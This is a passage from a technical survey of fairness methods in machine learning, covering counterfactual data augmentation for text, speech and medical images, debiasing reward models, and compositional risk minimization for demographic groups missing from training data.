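Gender bias fell in every comparison, but the results for race and age were mixed. Age may be harder because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago". FairBERTa was about as accurate as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks.

### Adding context to the copies

Simple swapping can make a model worse at language because the copies differ from natural text. Parihar and colleagues try to prevent this with Context-CDA. After a program swaps the gendered words, a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrases each copy with more context. The smaller model being debiased then helps to filter the results. A copy counts as uncertain if several rephrasings of it differ widely in meaning, and Parihar and colleagues discard the most uncertain 30%.

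They tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are the results for BERT and GPT-2. The stereotype score, from the StereoSet test, is the share of cases in which the model rates a stereotype as more likely than its opposite, so 50% is again ideal. The language score is the share in which it rates a meaningful phrase as more likely than a meaningless one.

| Model and training | Stereotype score (%) | CrowS-Pairs (%) | Language score (%) |
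|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, simple swapping | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, simple swapping | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

Context-CDA recovered most of the lost language quality but reduced bias only slightly more than simple swapping did. For GPT-2, it did slightly worse than swapping on CrowS-Pairs. When Parihar and colleagues trained the models to guess people's occupations from short biographies, the gap between men and women was about the same with either method. All five models are small by current standards, and the experiments cover only two genders.

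### Penalising different outputs

Adding copies encourages a model to treat both versions of a text alike, but does not require it to. Garg and colleagues (2019), as Demir and colleagues describe their work, added a penalty for any difference between a classifier's outputs on a comment x and its swapped copy x′. In a simple form, training minimises

prediction error on x + λ × |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a comment scores 0.9 for hatefulness and its copy scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.3λ. The copy doesn't need a label of its own, but the penalty still assumes that both versions deserve the same score.

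Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that treating both versions alike can still leave differences between groups. An employer's model may give every reference the same score as its gender-swapped copy and still favour men if referees describe men and women in different terms.

Demir and colleagues adapted the idea to chatbots, whose answers are harder to compare than scores. They first gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, further training on requests that don't refer to people. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the *reward model*, scores several answers to each request and the chatbot learns to produce answers like the highest-scoring ones.

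The reward model was itself biased. In 69% of comparisons, it scored the same answer higher when the request mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and in 74% it scored the answer higher for a man than for a woman. It also gave higher scores to answers written for the group named in the request. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore made the chatbot more helpful but widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions.

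Demir and colleagues tried four remedies:

- **Matching words.** Training penalises differences between the probabilities of the next word under the two requests. This worked well on yes-or-no decisions but poorly on longer answers. Asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the chatbot described someone who promotes gender inclusion, while for a man it mostly described ordinary management.
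- **Averaging rewards.** Each answer gets the average of its reward and its swapped copy's reward. This does not penalise a gap, since rewards of 10 and 2 average 6 and beat rewards of 5 and 5.
- **Matching average rewards.** Training penalises a difference between the average rewards for the two requests. But the reward model may use a different scale for each request, so equal rewards need not mean equally good answers.
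- **Matching average rewards under the same request.** The program rewrites the answers for men as if they were for women, and the reward model scores both sets under the woman's request. It then does the reverse.

With x and x′ for the two requests, y and y′ for the answers to them, r for the reward and τ for the word swap, the last method minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

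Three other language models, acting as judges, rated its longer answers the best. All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. When the training data also included requests that need different answers, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was as large as with ordinary training.

### Loans, income and moderation

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested counterfactual data augmentation on three datasets about credit, income and employment. They turned each record into text, such as "sex is Male. age is 31", and added a copy with the sex and related attributes changed. In one set-up, a language model converted the text into numbers for a simple classifier. These are the results for German Credit, a set of loan records, without and with the copies:

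| Language model | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 80.3 → 70.5 | 0.079 → 0.012 | 0.171 → 0.094 |
| Gemma-2 | 81.6 → 74.1 | 0.063 → 0.035 | 0.094 → 0.058 |
| Phi-3 | 79.5 → 70.7 | 0.038 → 0.040 | 0.097 → 0.099 |

About 70% of the borrowers in German Credit are good risks, so approving everyone would be right about that often. Two of the classifiers were hardly more accurate than that after augmentation. The smaller gaps for Llama may therefore partly reflect a classifier that no longer distinguishes well between good and bad borrowers. Accuracy did not fall like this on the other two datasets, or when Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the language models to make the decisions directly. Across all the experiments, augmentation led to a statistically significant improvement only in equalized odds.

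In the Dutch moderation study, training on swapped posts raised accuracy from 75% to between 77% and 79%, depending on the method. Bauer and colleagues report that fairness also improved. But the F1 score for violent posts fell from 0.53 to between 0.43 and 0.52, perhaps because only 46 of the original posts that named a group were violent.

In hiring, researchers have mainly used swapped names to audit finished systems, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) does with fourteen models. These audits can reveal bias, but they do not test whether training on swapped applications would remove it.

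### Changing a voice

A recording has no separate word to change for the speaker's sex, age or accent. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, that a voice carries these attributes in the same signal as the spoken words. Shifting the pitch and the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) can change the speaker's apparent sex. For larger changes, voice conversion uses a neural network to resynthesise the recording in another voice or accent. In speech recognition, copying the original label to the altered recording is fairly safe, because the transcript stays the same whoever seems to be speaking.

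Lin and colleagues describe work by Fucci and colleagues, who shifted pitch and formants to make some speakers sound like the other gender. This added female-sounding voices to the training data, and their system then made fewer errors on women's speech. Lin and colleagues also describe work by Sarı and colleagues, who changed speakers' apparent gender, age and education and penalised differences between the outputs for the original and changed versions, as in the text methods.

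Accents have proved harder to handle this way. Klumpp and colleagues converted American English recordings into seven non-native accents while keeping each speaker's voice. Training on the converted speech improved recognition only for those accents, and it increased errors on some accents for a model that had first learned from native speech. A developer who wants to cover every accent would therefore probably need examples of each.

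The converted recording may also differ from the original in unintended ways. Lin and colleagues note that voice conversion disturbs speaking rate and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Conversion can also fail to change the protected attribute. When Zhang and colleagues gave non-native Dutch recordings new voices, the accents stayed the same, so the new recordings added speakers without providing counterfactual records. Consent is another problem, because people who agreed to be recorded may not have agreed to have their voices altered to suggest another sex or ethnicity.

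### Cues that word lists miss

Bauer and colleagues found a term from their list in only 2,649 posts, about a tenth of the dataset. Many of the other posts presumably did not mention a group, but the list also left out plurals, so it missed some posts that did. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their program misses names and implicit cues, but they did not measure the effect.

The model can still discriminate if the program that makes the copies misses a cue to the protected attribute. Suppose that 50 of the 100 comments about Muslims in the earlier example mention a mosque, and 40 of those 50 are hateful. The program changes "Muslims" to "Christians" in the copies but leaves "mosque" alone. The training data now contains 100 comments that mention a mosque, and 80 of them are hateful, which is the same share as before. The model can therefore learn to flag comments that mention mosques,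 and most of those will be about Muslims when the model is used.

Qian and colleagues leave words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged because they want to break the association between these words and gender. Adding every associated word to the list would work against this aim. If the program turned a female nurse into a male surgeon, for example, the copy would reinforce the stereotype.

### Labels that do not carry over

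As with repaired loan records, a copy may need a different label from the original. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck, a set of test sentences for moderation software that includes 553 templates naming a group. Of these templates, 421 work for all seven groups with the same label, but the other 132, nearly a quarter, apply only to some groups. Most of the 132 involve slurs that group members have reclaimed and use about themselves without hatred. If a program replaces such a word with a slur that its targets have not reclaimed, the copied label "not hateful" may be wrong.

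Copied labels are more reliable for the 421 shared templates, and current models still fail on some of them. Wang and Song tested four language models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. Yet one, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It tended to explain hostility towards women as personal dislike. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap. Training on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned might help, but Wang and Song did not test this.

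### Stereotype scores and real decisions

Researchers often judge these methods by stereotype scores, but a better score does not guarantee fairer decisions. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) evaluated seven language models on short bias tests and on realistic writing tasks, such as bedtime stories. The short tests identified the model that was least biased on the writing tasks only as often as a random guess would.

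Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight newer models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. When forced to guess, the models assigned elite surnames a probability of high status 6 to 62 percentage points higher than common surnames. The models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Changing only the surname had a negligible effect in five models, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Models that linked surnames to status more strongly did not reliably make more biased decisions, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

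Other evidence suggests that reducing stereotypes can help. Besides testing augmentation, Arzaghi and colleagues trained models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. The gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama-3.1. Across the three models, decisions about credit, income and employment became significantly fairer on all three measures, without a significant loss of accuracy. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found that biases in a language model can carry over to the tasks people give it, and suggested that earlier studies may have missed this because they measured bias in the model and bias in its task results in different ways.

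Stereotypes can therefore influence decisions, but the effect varies too much between models and tasks for a stereotype score to predict its size. An employer that trains a model on swapped references needs to compare the model's recommendations before and after training.

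## Generating images with the protected attribute changed

A counterfactual image should show the same scene or patient with a different apparent sex, age or skin tone. A program can edit a text by swapping words like "she", but it has to redraw a photograph or scan because cues to a person's gender appear throughout the image, even in its average colours.

### Encoding, changing and decoding

Many programs that edit an existing image follow three steps, which correspond to abduction, action and prediction in the loan example:

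1. **Encode.** A neural network turns the image x into a set of numbers z. These should describe everything about the image except its labelled attributes.
2. **Change.** The program replaces the attribute a with a′. If the user has supplied a causal graph, it also recomputes any other attributes that a affects.
3. **Decode.** A second network draws a new image from z and the new attributes.

The counterfactual image is x̃ = dec(z, a′), where z = enc(x) is the encoding of the original image x and a′ is the changed attribute. In training, the decoder reconstructs real images from z and their true attributes. If z still contains the person's sex, the decoder can ignore a′ and return much the same image. If z contains too little information about the person, the new image shows someone else.

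Early methods used adversarial training, in which two networks are trained against each other. Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, trained a generator to change the protected attribute. A second network was trained to distinguish generated images from real ones and to identify the attribute, so the generator had to produce realistic images with the requested attribute. The generator also had to restore the original image when changing the attribute back. They used the generated images for counterfactual data augmentation. *Gender Slopes* (2020) used similar edits to test image classifiers, altering the apparent gender or race of a face while holding features such as a smile fixed.

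More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt or a list of attributes. To edit a real image, a program can run the steps in reverse until only noise is left, use that noise as z, and generate the image again with one attribute changed.

### SocialCounterfactuals

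A diffusion model can also produce a set of matching pictures from scratch. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations, varying two attributes at a time from race, gender and physical characteristics. Changing a word in a caption often changes the background too. To limit this, they made the pictures in a set share attention maps, which link regions of a picture to words in the caption. The right amount of sharing varies, so they generated 100 candidate sets for each set of captions, or 5.4 million images in all.

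Howard and colleagues then filtered the images in three steps. First, each picture had to be similar enough to its caption and to the others in its set, as measured by CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. Next, another program removed indecent images. Finally, the researchers dropped sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes in enough of the pictures. About 3% of the images, or 170,832, remained. In a sample of the race and gender sets, 97.5% of the pictures matched their captions, up from 90.8% before the last filter.

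Howard and colleagues then searched the images with neutral phrases such as "a doctor". For this phrase, CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of how over-represented the most favoured combination is, so 0 means equal representation.

Training CLIP on 80% of the occupations lowered its average MaxSkew for race and gender on the other occupations from 1.02 to 0.77. This means the most favoured combination of race and gender went from about 2.8 times its equal share to about 2.2 times. Skew also fell on two sets of real photographs, from 0.269 to 0.219 and from 0.323 to 0.283, though these tests covered only one attribute at a time. CLIP lost some general ability, with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, falling from 59.3% to 55.4%. The filters may also have introduced a bias, because people whose attributes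 CLIP recognises poorly were less likely to stay in the dataset.

### Consistent predictions with unequal errors

As with swapped text, training on edited faces can make a classifier more consistent without making its errors more equal. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, changed the apparent sex of people in CelebA, the celebrity photographs used in the blond-hair task, and trained classifiers on the results. They tested how often a prediction changed when the sex did, and compared error rates for men and women in the original photographs:

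| Training | Predictions that changed with sex (%) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 10.3 | 47.1 |
| Edited copies added | 4.7 | 44.7 |
| Penalty for different predictions | 2.5 | 51.0 |

Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. The edits change the beard or jawline but not the hair length, so a classifier can still rely on it. Both measures improved when they also trained the classifier to imitate an ordinary one, which relied less on such features.

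### Chest X-rays and causal direction

Similar problems arise in medicine, where the attributes may also be causally related to the disease. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in about 187,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They assumed this causal graph:

age → effusion → lung volume, and age → lung volume

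Sex was another input to the generator, with no arrows to or from the other variables. Patients with an effusion were 63.1 years old on average and the others 58.7. This difference does not prove that age causes effusions, but some clinical evidence supports that assumption, and *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) made the same assumption in an earlier generator.

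The study compared three ways of carrying out the "change" step. Here is what each does when it removes the effusion from a 70-year-old's X-ray:

| Method | Age | Lung volume |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Stays at 70 | Stays the same |
| Undirected | Redrawn to fit a patient without an effusion | Redrawn to fit a patient without an effusion |
| Causal | Stays at 70 | Recomputed, because fluid compresses the lung |

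The undirected method uses statistical associations in both directions. In the test images, changing the effusion with this method shifted the patient's apparent age by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.5 for the deterministic method and 3.8 for the causal one. The deterministic method instead changes too little, because it leaves the effusion and the lung volume the same when someone changes the patient's age, although the graph implies that both may change.

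Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas next created a false link between sex and disease. At a bias level of 0.9, for instance, 90% of the men in the training data were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They generated one new image for each original, with these proportions reversed, so that half of each sex had an effusion in the combined data. This is joint balancing using generated images instead of weights. The edit here changes the disease but keeps the patient's sex, so the copy needs a new label.

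They trained classifiers to detect effusions at several bias levels, with between 1% and 100% of the labels available. The average AUC was 78.9% without generated images. Edited images raised it to 79.8% with the deterministic method, 81.5% with the undirected one and 81.7% with the causal one. Images of new patients raised it slightly more, to 80.7%, 82.2% and 82.3% respectively. Edited images look more realistic, but they can only be as varied as the patients they start from, which is a disadvantage when few labelled images are available. When every man in the data was healthy and every woman ill, no method raised the AUC above 53%, which is little better than guessing.

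The study also measured the gap in AUC between the best and worst of five age groups. On CheXpert, the gap was often largest without generated images, and the undirected method did the least to reduce it. The classifiers were then tested on MIMIC, a dataset from a different hospital. These are the results for edited images, with 10% of the training labels available:

| Added images | AUC | Gap between sexes | Gap between age groups |
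|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Deterministic | 0.891 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| Undirected | 0.894 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Causal | 0.897 | 0.019 | 0.067 |

The gap between the sexes was already small, and every method narrowed it slightly. The differences between the methods on age were statistically significant.

An invented example shows why the undirected method can correct sex and leave age disparities behind. Take 100 patients with an effusion, of whom 60 are over 60, and 100 without one, of whom 40 are over 60. The program makes one copy of each X-ray with the effusion added or removed:

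| Training data | Over 60, among images with an effusion | Over 60, among images without one |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Originals and copies, age kept | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Originals and copies, age redrawn | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

If each copy keeps the patient's age, age no longer predicts the disease. But if the program redraws the age to fit the new diagnosis, age and disease are associated in the copies as they are in the originals, and a classifier can still use signs of age. Sex becomes balanced either way, because the graph does not connect it to the effusion and every copy keeps the patient's sex. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas think the undirected method may even strengthen the link between age and disease, since it produced many young healthy patients and many old ill ones.

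The deterministic method reduced the age gap at least as much as the causal one, so avoiding this fault does not require a causal graph. A graph does let a single method handle changes to any of the variables, provided its arrows point the right way. In an experiment with coloured digits, reversing the arrows made the causal method perform about as badly as the worse of the other two methods on each measure. The study therefore suggests using a simpler method when the graph is uncertain.

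The results from MIMIC are encouraging because fairness often fails to carry over to new hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts from a classifier made it fairer on data like its training data, but not reliably on data from elsewhere. Still, MIMIC is only one other dataset, and its results cover only one disease.

### Other trials with medical images

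Other researchers have generated images of new patients with a chosen disease, sex, age or ethnicity instead of editing existing images. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added such images to three kinds of medical data. For chest X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes fell by 44.6%. In a test on skin diseases, the training data had at most 100 real images from the less represented sex. Adding generated images increased the share of dangerous conditions the classifier detected in Australian patients by 63.5% and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. This result may be unusually favourable because the sex with fewer real training images was more common among the Australian patients.

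Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 chest X-rays by pairing radiologists' findings with every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups. Training on the generated images first and real X-rays afterwards raised the average AUC by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% when the two were mixed.

The second method also reduced the underdiagnosis gap by an average of 19.3%. This gap is the difference between intersectional groups in how often the classifier labels an ill patient as healthy. Gaps in AUC changed less consistently. The AUC gap between groups defined by sex and ethnicity fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on CheXpert but stayed at 0.149 on MIMIC. The gap between groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.295 to 0.315 on PadChest, a Spanish dataset.

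*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compared adding edited images to the training data with a form of balancing, duplicating images from scarce combinations. The misleading cue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which is informative about illness because very ill patients are often X-rayed lying down. When the cue was strongest, changing the direction in an image changed the classifier's diagnosis 59.3% of the time. Adding edited images reduced this to 11.5%, close to the level without the misleading cue. Duplicating images did not achieve this. The comparison probably favours the edited images somewhat, because the test also used edited images.

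### Checking an edited image

A realistic picture can still be a poor counterfactual, so Xing and colleagues check four things:

- **Effectiveness:** whether a separate classifier detects the new attribute and finds the other attributes unchanged.
- **Composition:** whether the image stays the same when the program encodes and decodes it without changing anything.
- **Reversibility:** whether changing the attribute and then changing it back restores the original.
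- **Realism:** whether the edited images as a group resemble real ones.

They applied these checks to four generators, including their own model, RadCF, and a hierarchical VAE, an older type of encoder and decoder. The table shows the results when each generator changed the patient's sex.

| Generator | New sex detected (%) | Original effusion status still detected (%) | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|
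| Hierarchical VAE | 98.1 | 66.5 | 0.135 |
| Diffusion | 74.3 | 85.4 | 0.072 |
| Image-space flow | 81.8 | 88.7 | 0.037 |
| RadCF | 96.4 | 80.7 | 0.073 |

The generators that changed the sex most reliably were also the most likely to alter the evidence for the diagnosis. With RadCF, the effusion status no longer matched the original in nearly a fifth of the images, although the classifier used to check them may have been wrong about some. A developer who copies the old diagnosis to such images adds wrong labels. This causes label bias if it happens more often when the generator turns men into women than the reverse.

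No single check is enough to judge a generator. When the hierarchical VAE changed a patient's age, it preserved the effusion status 95.8% of the time and had a reversal error of almost zero. But it missed the requested age by more than any other generator, so it probably changed the images very little.

Clinicians can catch errors that a classifier misses. Dermatologists diagnosed Ktena and colleagues' generated skin images about as accurately as real ones. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists rated X-rays without knowing which generator had made them. Some of the images showed groups absent from the generator's training data. Both studies used images of newly generated patients. Judging an edited image is harder because a radiologist also has to decide whether it and the original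 could show the same person.

### Stereotypes in the generator

Image generators are trained on the same kind of unbalanced data they are supposed to correct. The program that Jung and colleagues used to edit faces tended to remove makeup when it made women look like men. Five people checked the edited test images and kept only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from a second dataset. They had to accept changes in makeup because rejecting them would have ruled out many otherwise good pairs. No one checked the images used for training in this way.

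In medical images, changing the disease can also change the protected attribute. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard technique for making a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely also shifted patients' apparent race and sex when the user changed only a medical finding. Applying the technique separately to the attribute being changed and to the others reduced this effect.

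Generators also tend to be worst at producing images of the groups that most need extra images. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues call this the "imbalanced generator problem". In their training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each.

Automatic checks that discard failed images can hide how often a generator fails for a particular group. Moroianu and colleagues rejected an image if classifiers did not detect the requested sex, ethnicity and age, and abandoned a prompt after repeated failures. They had requested equal numbers from each ethnic group, but 58,025 of the 58,558 abandoned prompts were for Asian patients, the group with the fewest real X-rays. They abandoned 37% of the prompts for Asian patients, compared with less than 0.2% for every other group.

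## Learning about missing groups from the attributes they share

A lender that has no files on disabled women has nothing to reweight, repair or edit for them. It may still have files on disabled men and on women without disabilities, and a model could try to learn about disabled women from those. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work out when this is possible. They study *compositional shift*, a change between training and use in which new combinations of already seen attribute values appear. Write z = (z₁, …, z_m) for a person's values on m attributes and x for the rest of the record. The shift has to meet two conditions:

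- Every attribute value also appeared in training, even if some combinations did not. If no disabled person of either sex has ever applied, the lender cannot learn about disabled women this way.
- People with the same attributes have the same distribution of features in training and in use. A recession that lowered only disabled people's incomes would break this condition.

The outcome counts as one of the attributes, so blond men are a group in the blond-hair task.

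### Adding up attributes

Mahajan and colleagues assume that each attribute value has an *energy*, which is a penalty for features that do not fit it. In a photograph, the energy for "glasses" is low if something like glasses is visible, and the energy for "hat" works the same way. A photograph is typical of people with glasses and a hat if the two penalties add up to little:

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z)

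Z(z) is the number that makes the probabilities for the group add up to 1. Each energy can depend on the features in a complicated way, but no energy is assigned to a combination of attributes. The formula can therefore describe only what follows about disabled women from their being disabled and their being women.

Suppose incomes follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, with these averages in thousands:

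| | Not disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 34 |
| Women | 36 | ? |

The average is 34 for disabled men and 40 for men without disabilities, so the effect of disability is −6. If disability has the same effect on women, and the average for women without disabilities is 36, then the average for disabled women is 36 − 6 = 30. The same calculation works for the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, so the assumption determines the whole distribution and not only its average.

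### Which groups a model can recover

To see which sums are possible, write each group as a list of ones and zeros that stand for man, woman, not disabled and disabled:

(1, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The *discrete affine hull* of the seen groups contains every group whose list one can obtain in this way, as a weighted sum of seen lists with weights that total 1. Here the weights are 1, −1 and 1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that learning extends to every group in the hull:

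1. Suppose a model has learned the correct distribution for each seen group. Its total energy for that group is then correct up to a constant, because a constant only changes Z.
2. The energy of a missing group is a weighted sum of the energies of seen groups, so it is also correct up to a constant.
3. The probabilities for the missing group must total 1, which removes the constant.

A model cannot learn about any other missing groups this way. Suppose the lender has files only on disabled men, who earn 34 on average, and women without disabilities, who earn 36. The two groups have no attribute value in common, so the difference could be due to sex, disability or any mix of both, and any average for disabled women fits the data equally well. The general proof relies on the same ambiguity, since a model can move energy from one attribute to another without changing its predictions for any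 seen group.

With two attributes, a grid shows which groups are in the hull. Each row is a value of one attribute, each column is a value of the other, and each cell is a group. Linking the seen groups that share a row or a column forms clusters. The model can fill in a missing group if its row and column belong to the same cluster, but not otherwise.

### How many groups are enough

The lender with 80 possible groups can start with one of them, such as young men without disabilities from the largest ethnic group, and change one attribute at a time. It needs one group of women, four other ethnic groups, three other age bands and one disabled group:

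1 + (2 − 1) + (5 − 1) + (4 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 10

The hull of these ten groups contains all 80. Adding a yes-or-no outcome turns the 80 groups into 160 cells, of which 11 are needed. At 100 records per cell, that is 1,100 records instead of 16,000.

Estimating a missing group this way loses precision. To estimate the average income of a group that differs from the starting one in all four attributes, the lender adds the averages of four groups and subtracts the starting group's average three times, so the random errors in all five averages accumulate. With 100 files per group and the same spread of incomes in each, the estimate is only about as precise as an average over eight files from the missing group itself.

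Covering every pair of values, as in the covering arrays described earlier, is a different requirement. The four groups in the example with sex, age and disability happen to meet both requirements, since disabled women over 60 are half the sum of the last three rows, minus half the first row. But nine profiles can cover every pair of values for forty yes-or-no attributes, while the additive method needs at least 41 because it has to estimate a baseline and a separate effect for each attribute. A dataset description could therefore usefully list which missing groups are in the hull.

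A lender cannot choose who applies. For groups drawn at random from m attributes with d values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that

2c(md + d log d)

draws are enough with a probability greater than 1 − 1/c, provided d is large. There are dᵐ possible groups. If ten counts as large, then for ten attributes with ten values each, 2,460 draws would be enough with a probability above 90%, although there are ten billion possible groups. The lender's attributes have fewer values than that, and its applicants are not a random selection of groups, so it should check the hull of its own files instead of relying on this bound.

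### Compositional risk minimization step by step

Learning the full distribution of photographs in each group is difficult, largely because Z(z) is so hard to calculate. *Compositional risk minimization* (CRM) avoids this by training a classifier:

1. **Count.** Calculate the share p(z) of each seen group in the training data.
2. **Train.** A neural network produces one energy for each attribute value. In the blond-hair task there are four: blond, not blond, man and woman. The score of a seen group is log p(z) minus its energies and minus a correction B(z), which the network learns in place of log Z(z). Training adjusts the network until the correct group tends to have the highest score.
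3. **Extend the correction.** Calculate a new correction B*(z) for every group, including missing ones, from the training photographs.
4. **Predict.** For a new photograph, score all the groups again with B*(z), treating them as equally common. Add the probabilities of blond men and blond women to get the probability that the person is blond.

With E(x, z) for a group's total energy, the correction in the third step is

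B*(z) = log of the average over x of [exp(−E(x, z)) / Σ exp(score(x, z̃))]

where the sum runs over the seen groups z̃. The prediction in the fourth step is

q(z | x) ∝ q(z) × exp(−E(x, z) − B*(z))

where q(z) is the assumed share of each group. The developer has to know the attributes of everyone in the training data, but not those of new people.

A standard classifier trained to identify groups would assign zero probability to a missing group. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, has a related weakness. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that controlling the error of the known groups does not directly control the error of a missing group.

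### Tests with one group removed

To test CRM, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of several benchmarks and kept it in the test data. Besides the four benchmarks described earlier, they used MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and NICO++, which contains 60 kinds of object in six settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the removals, with the best of six rival methods for each dataset:

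| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival | CRM | CRM, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 39.0 |

On NICO++, CRM's lead is smaller than the margin of error. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but it misclassified most images from the worst group. The last two columns are similar for this dataset because its training data lacks 23 of the 360 groups in both cases.

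The CelebA results differ greatly between the four removals, which the average doesn't show. *Logit correction*, one of the competing methods, adjusts a classifier's scores to account for how often each answer occurs with each cue.

| Missing group | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without blond hair | 37.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Men without blond hair | 86.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
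| Blond women | 4.0 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 73.3 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 88.0 |

In each of the first three cases, another method did about as well as CRM, but it was a different one each time. CRM was far ahead only when blond men were missing. That is also the most realistic case, since blond men are the scarcest group in the original data.

Much of the improvement comes from treating all groups as equally common, as balancing does. When Mahajan and colleagues used the true group shares in the CelebA test data instead, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%. Using the original B(z) instead of the extended correction also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 58.9%.

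CRM's advantage grew with the number of attributes. On a version of CelebA with 32 groups, which added labels for glasses, hats and earrings, its worst-group accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for the next-best method and 0.9% for ordinary training. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 91.0% compared with 94.8% for ordinary training.

Even there, the model trained on 31 of the 32 groups, a much larger share than 11 of 160. Mahajan and colleagues removed far more groups only in artificial data built to satisfy the additive assumption. With two attributes, training on 20% of the groups kept accuracy within about 10% of the result with all groups. With seven to nine yes-or-no attributes, 10% of the groups were enough. It is still unknown whether so few groups would be enough with real people's records.

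### New combinations and more data

CRM imposes additivity on the classifier. Ordinary networks can also develop it, but apparently only after seeing many combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch to recognise two attributes, such as shape and colour. They trained on some combinations and tested on the others. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two of its three combinations, accuracy was close to 100% on seen combinations but fell by about 78% for handwritten digits in unseen colours. In a harder setting, where each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% even with four times as many images of the same combinations.

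More combinations helped a great deal:

| Combinations seen in training | Features the network learned | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Misleading cues | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Informative about each attribute, but only partly additive | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Close to additive | Above 90% on most datasets |

Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value are enough if the features are perfectly additive and the values have sufficiently distinct effects. But a network that the lender trains from scratch may need examples from most of the groups before its features become additive.

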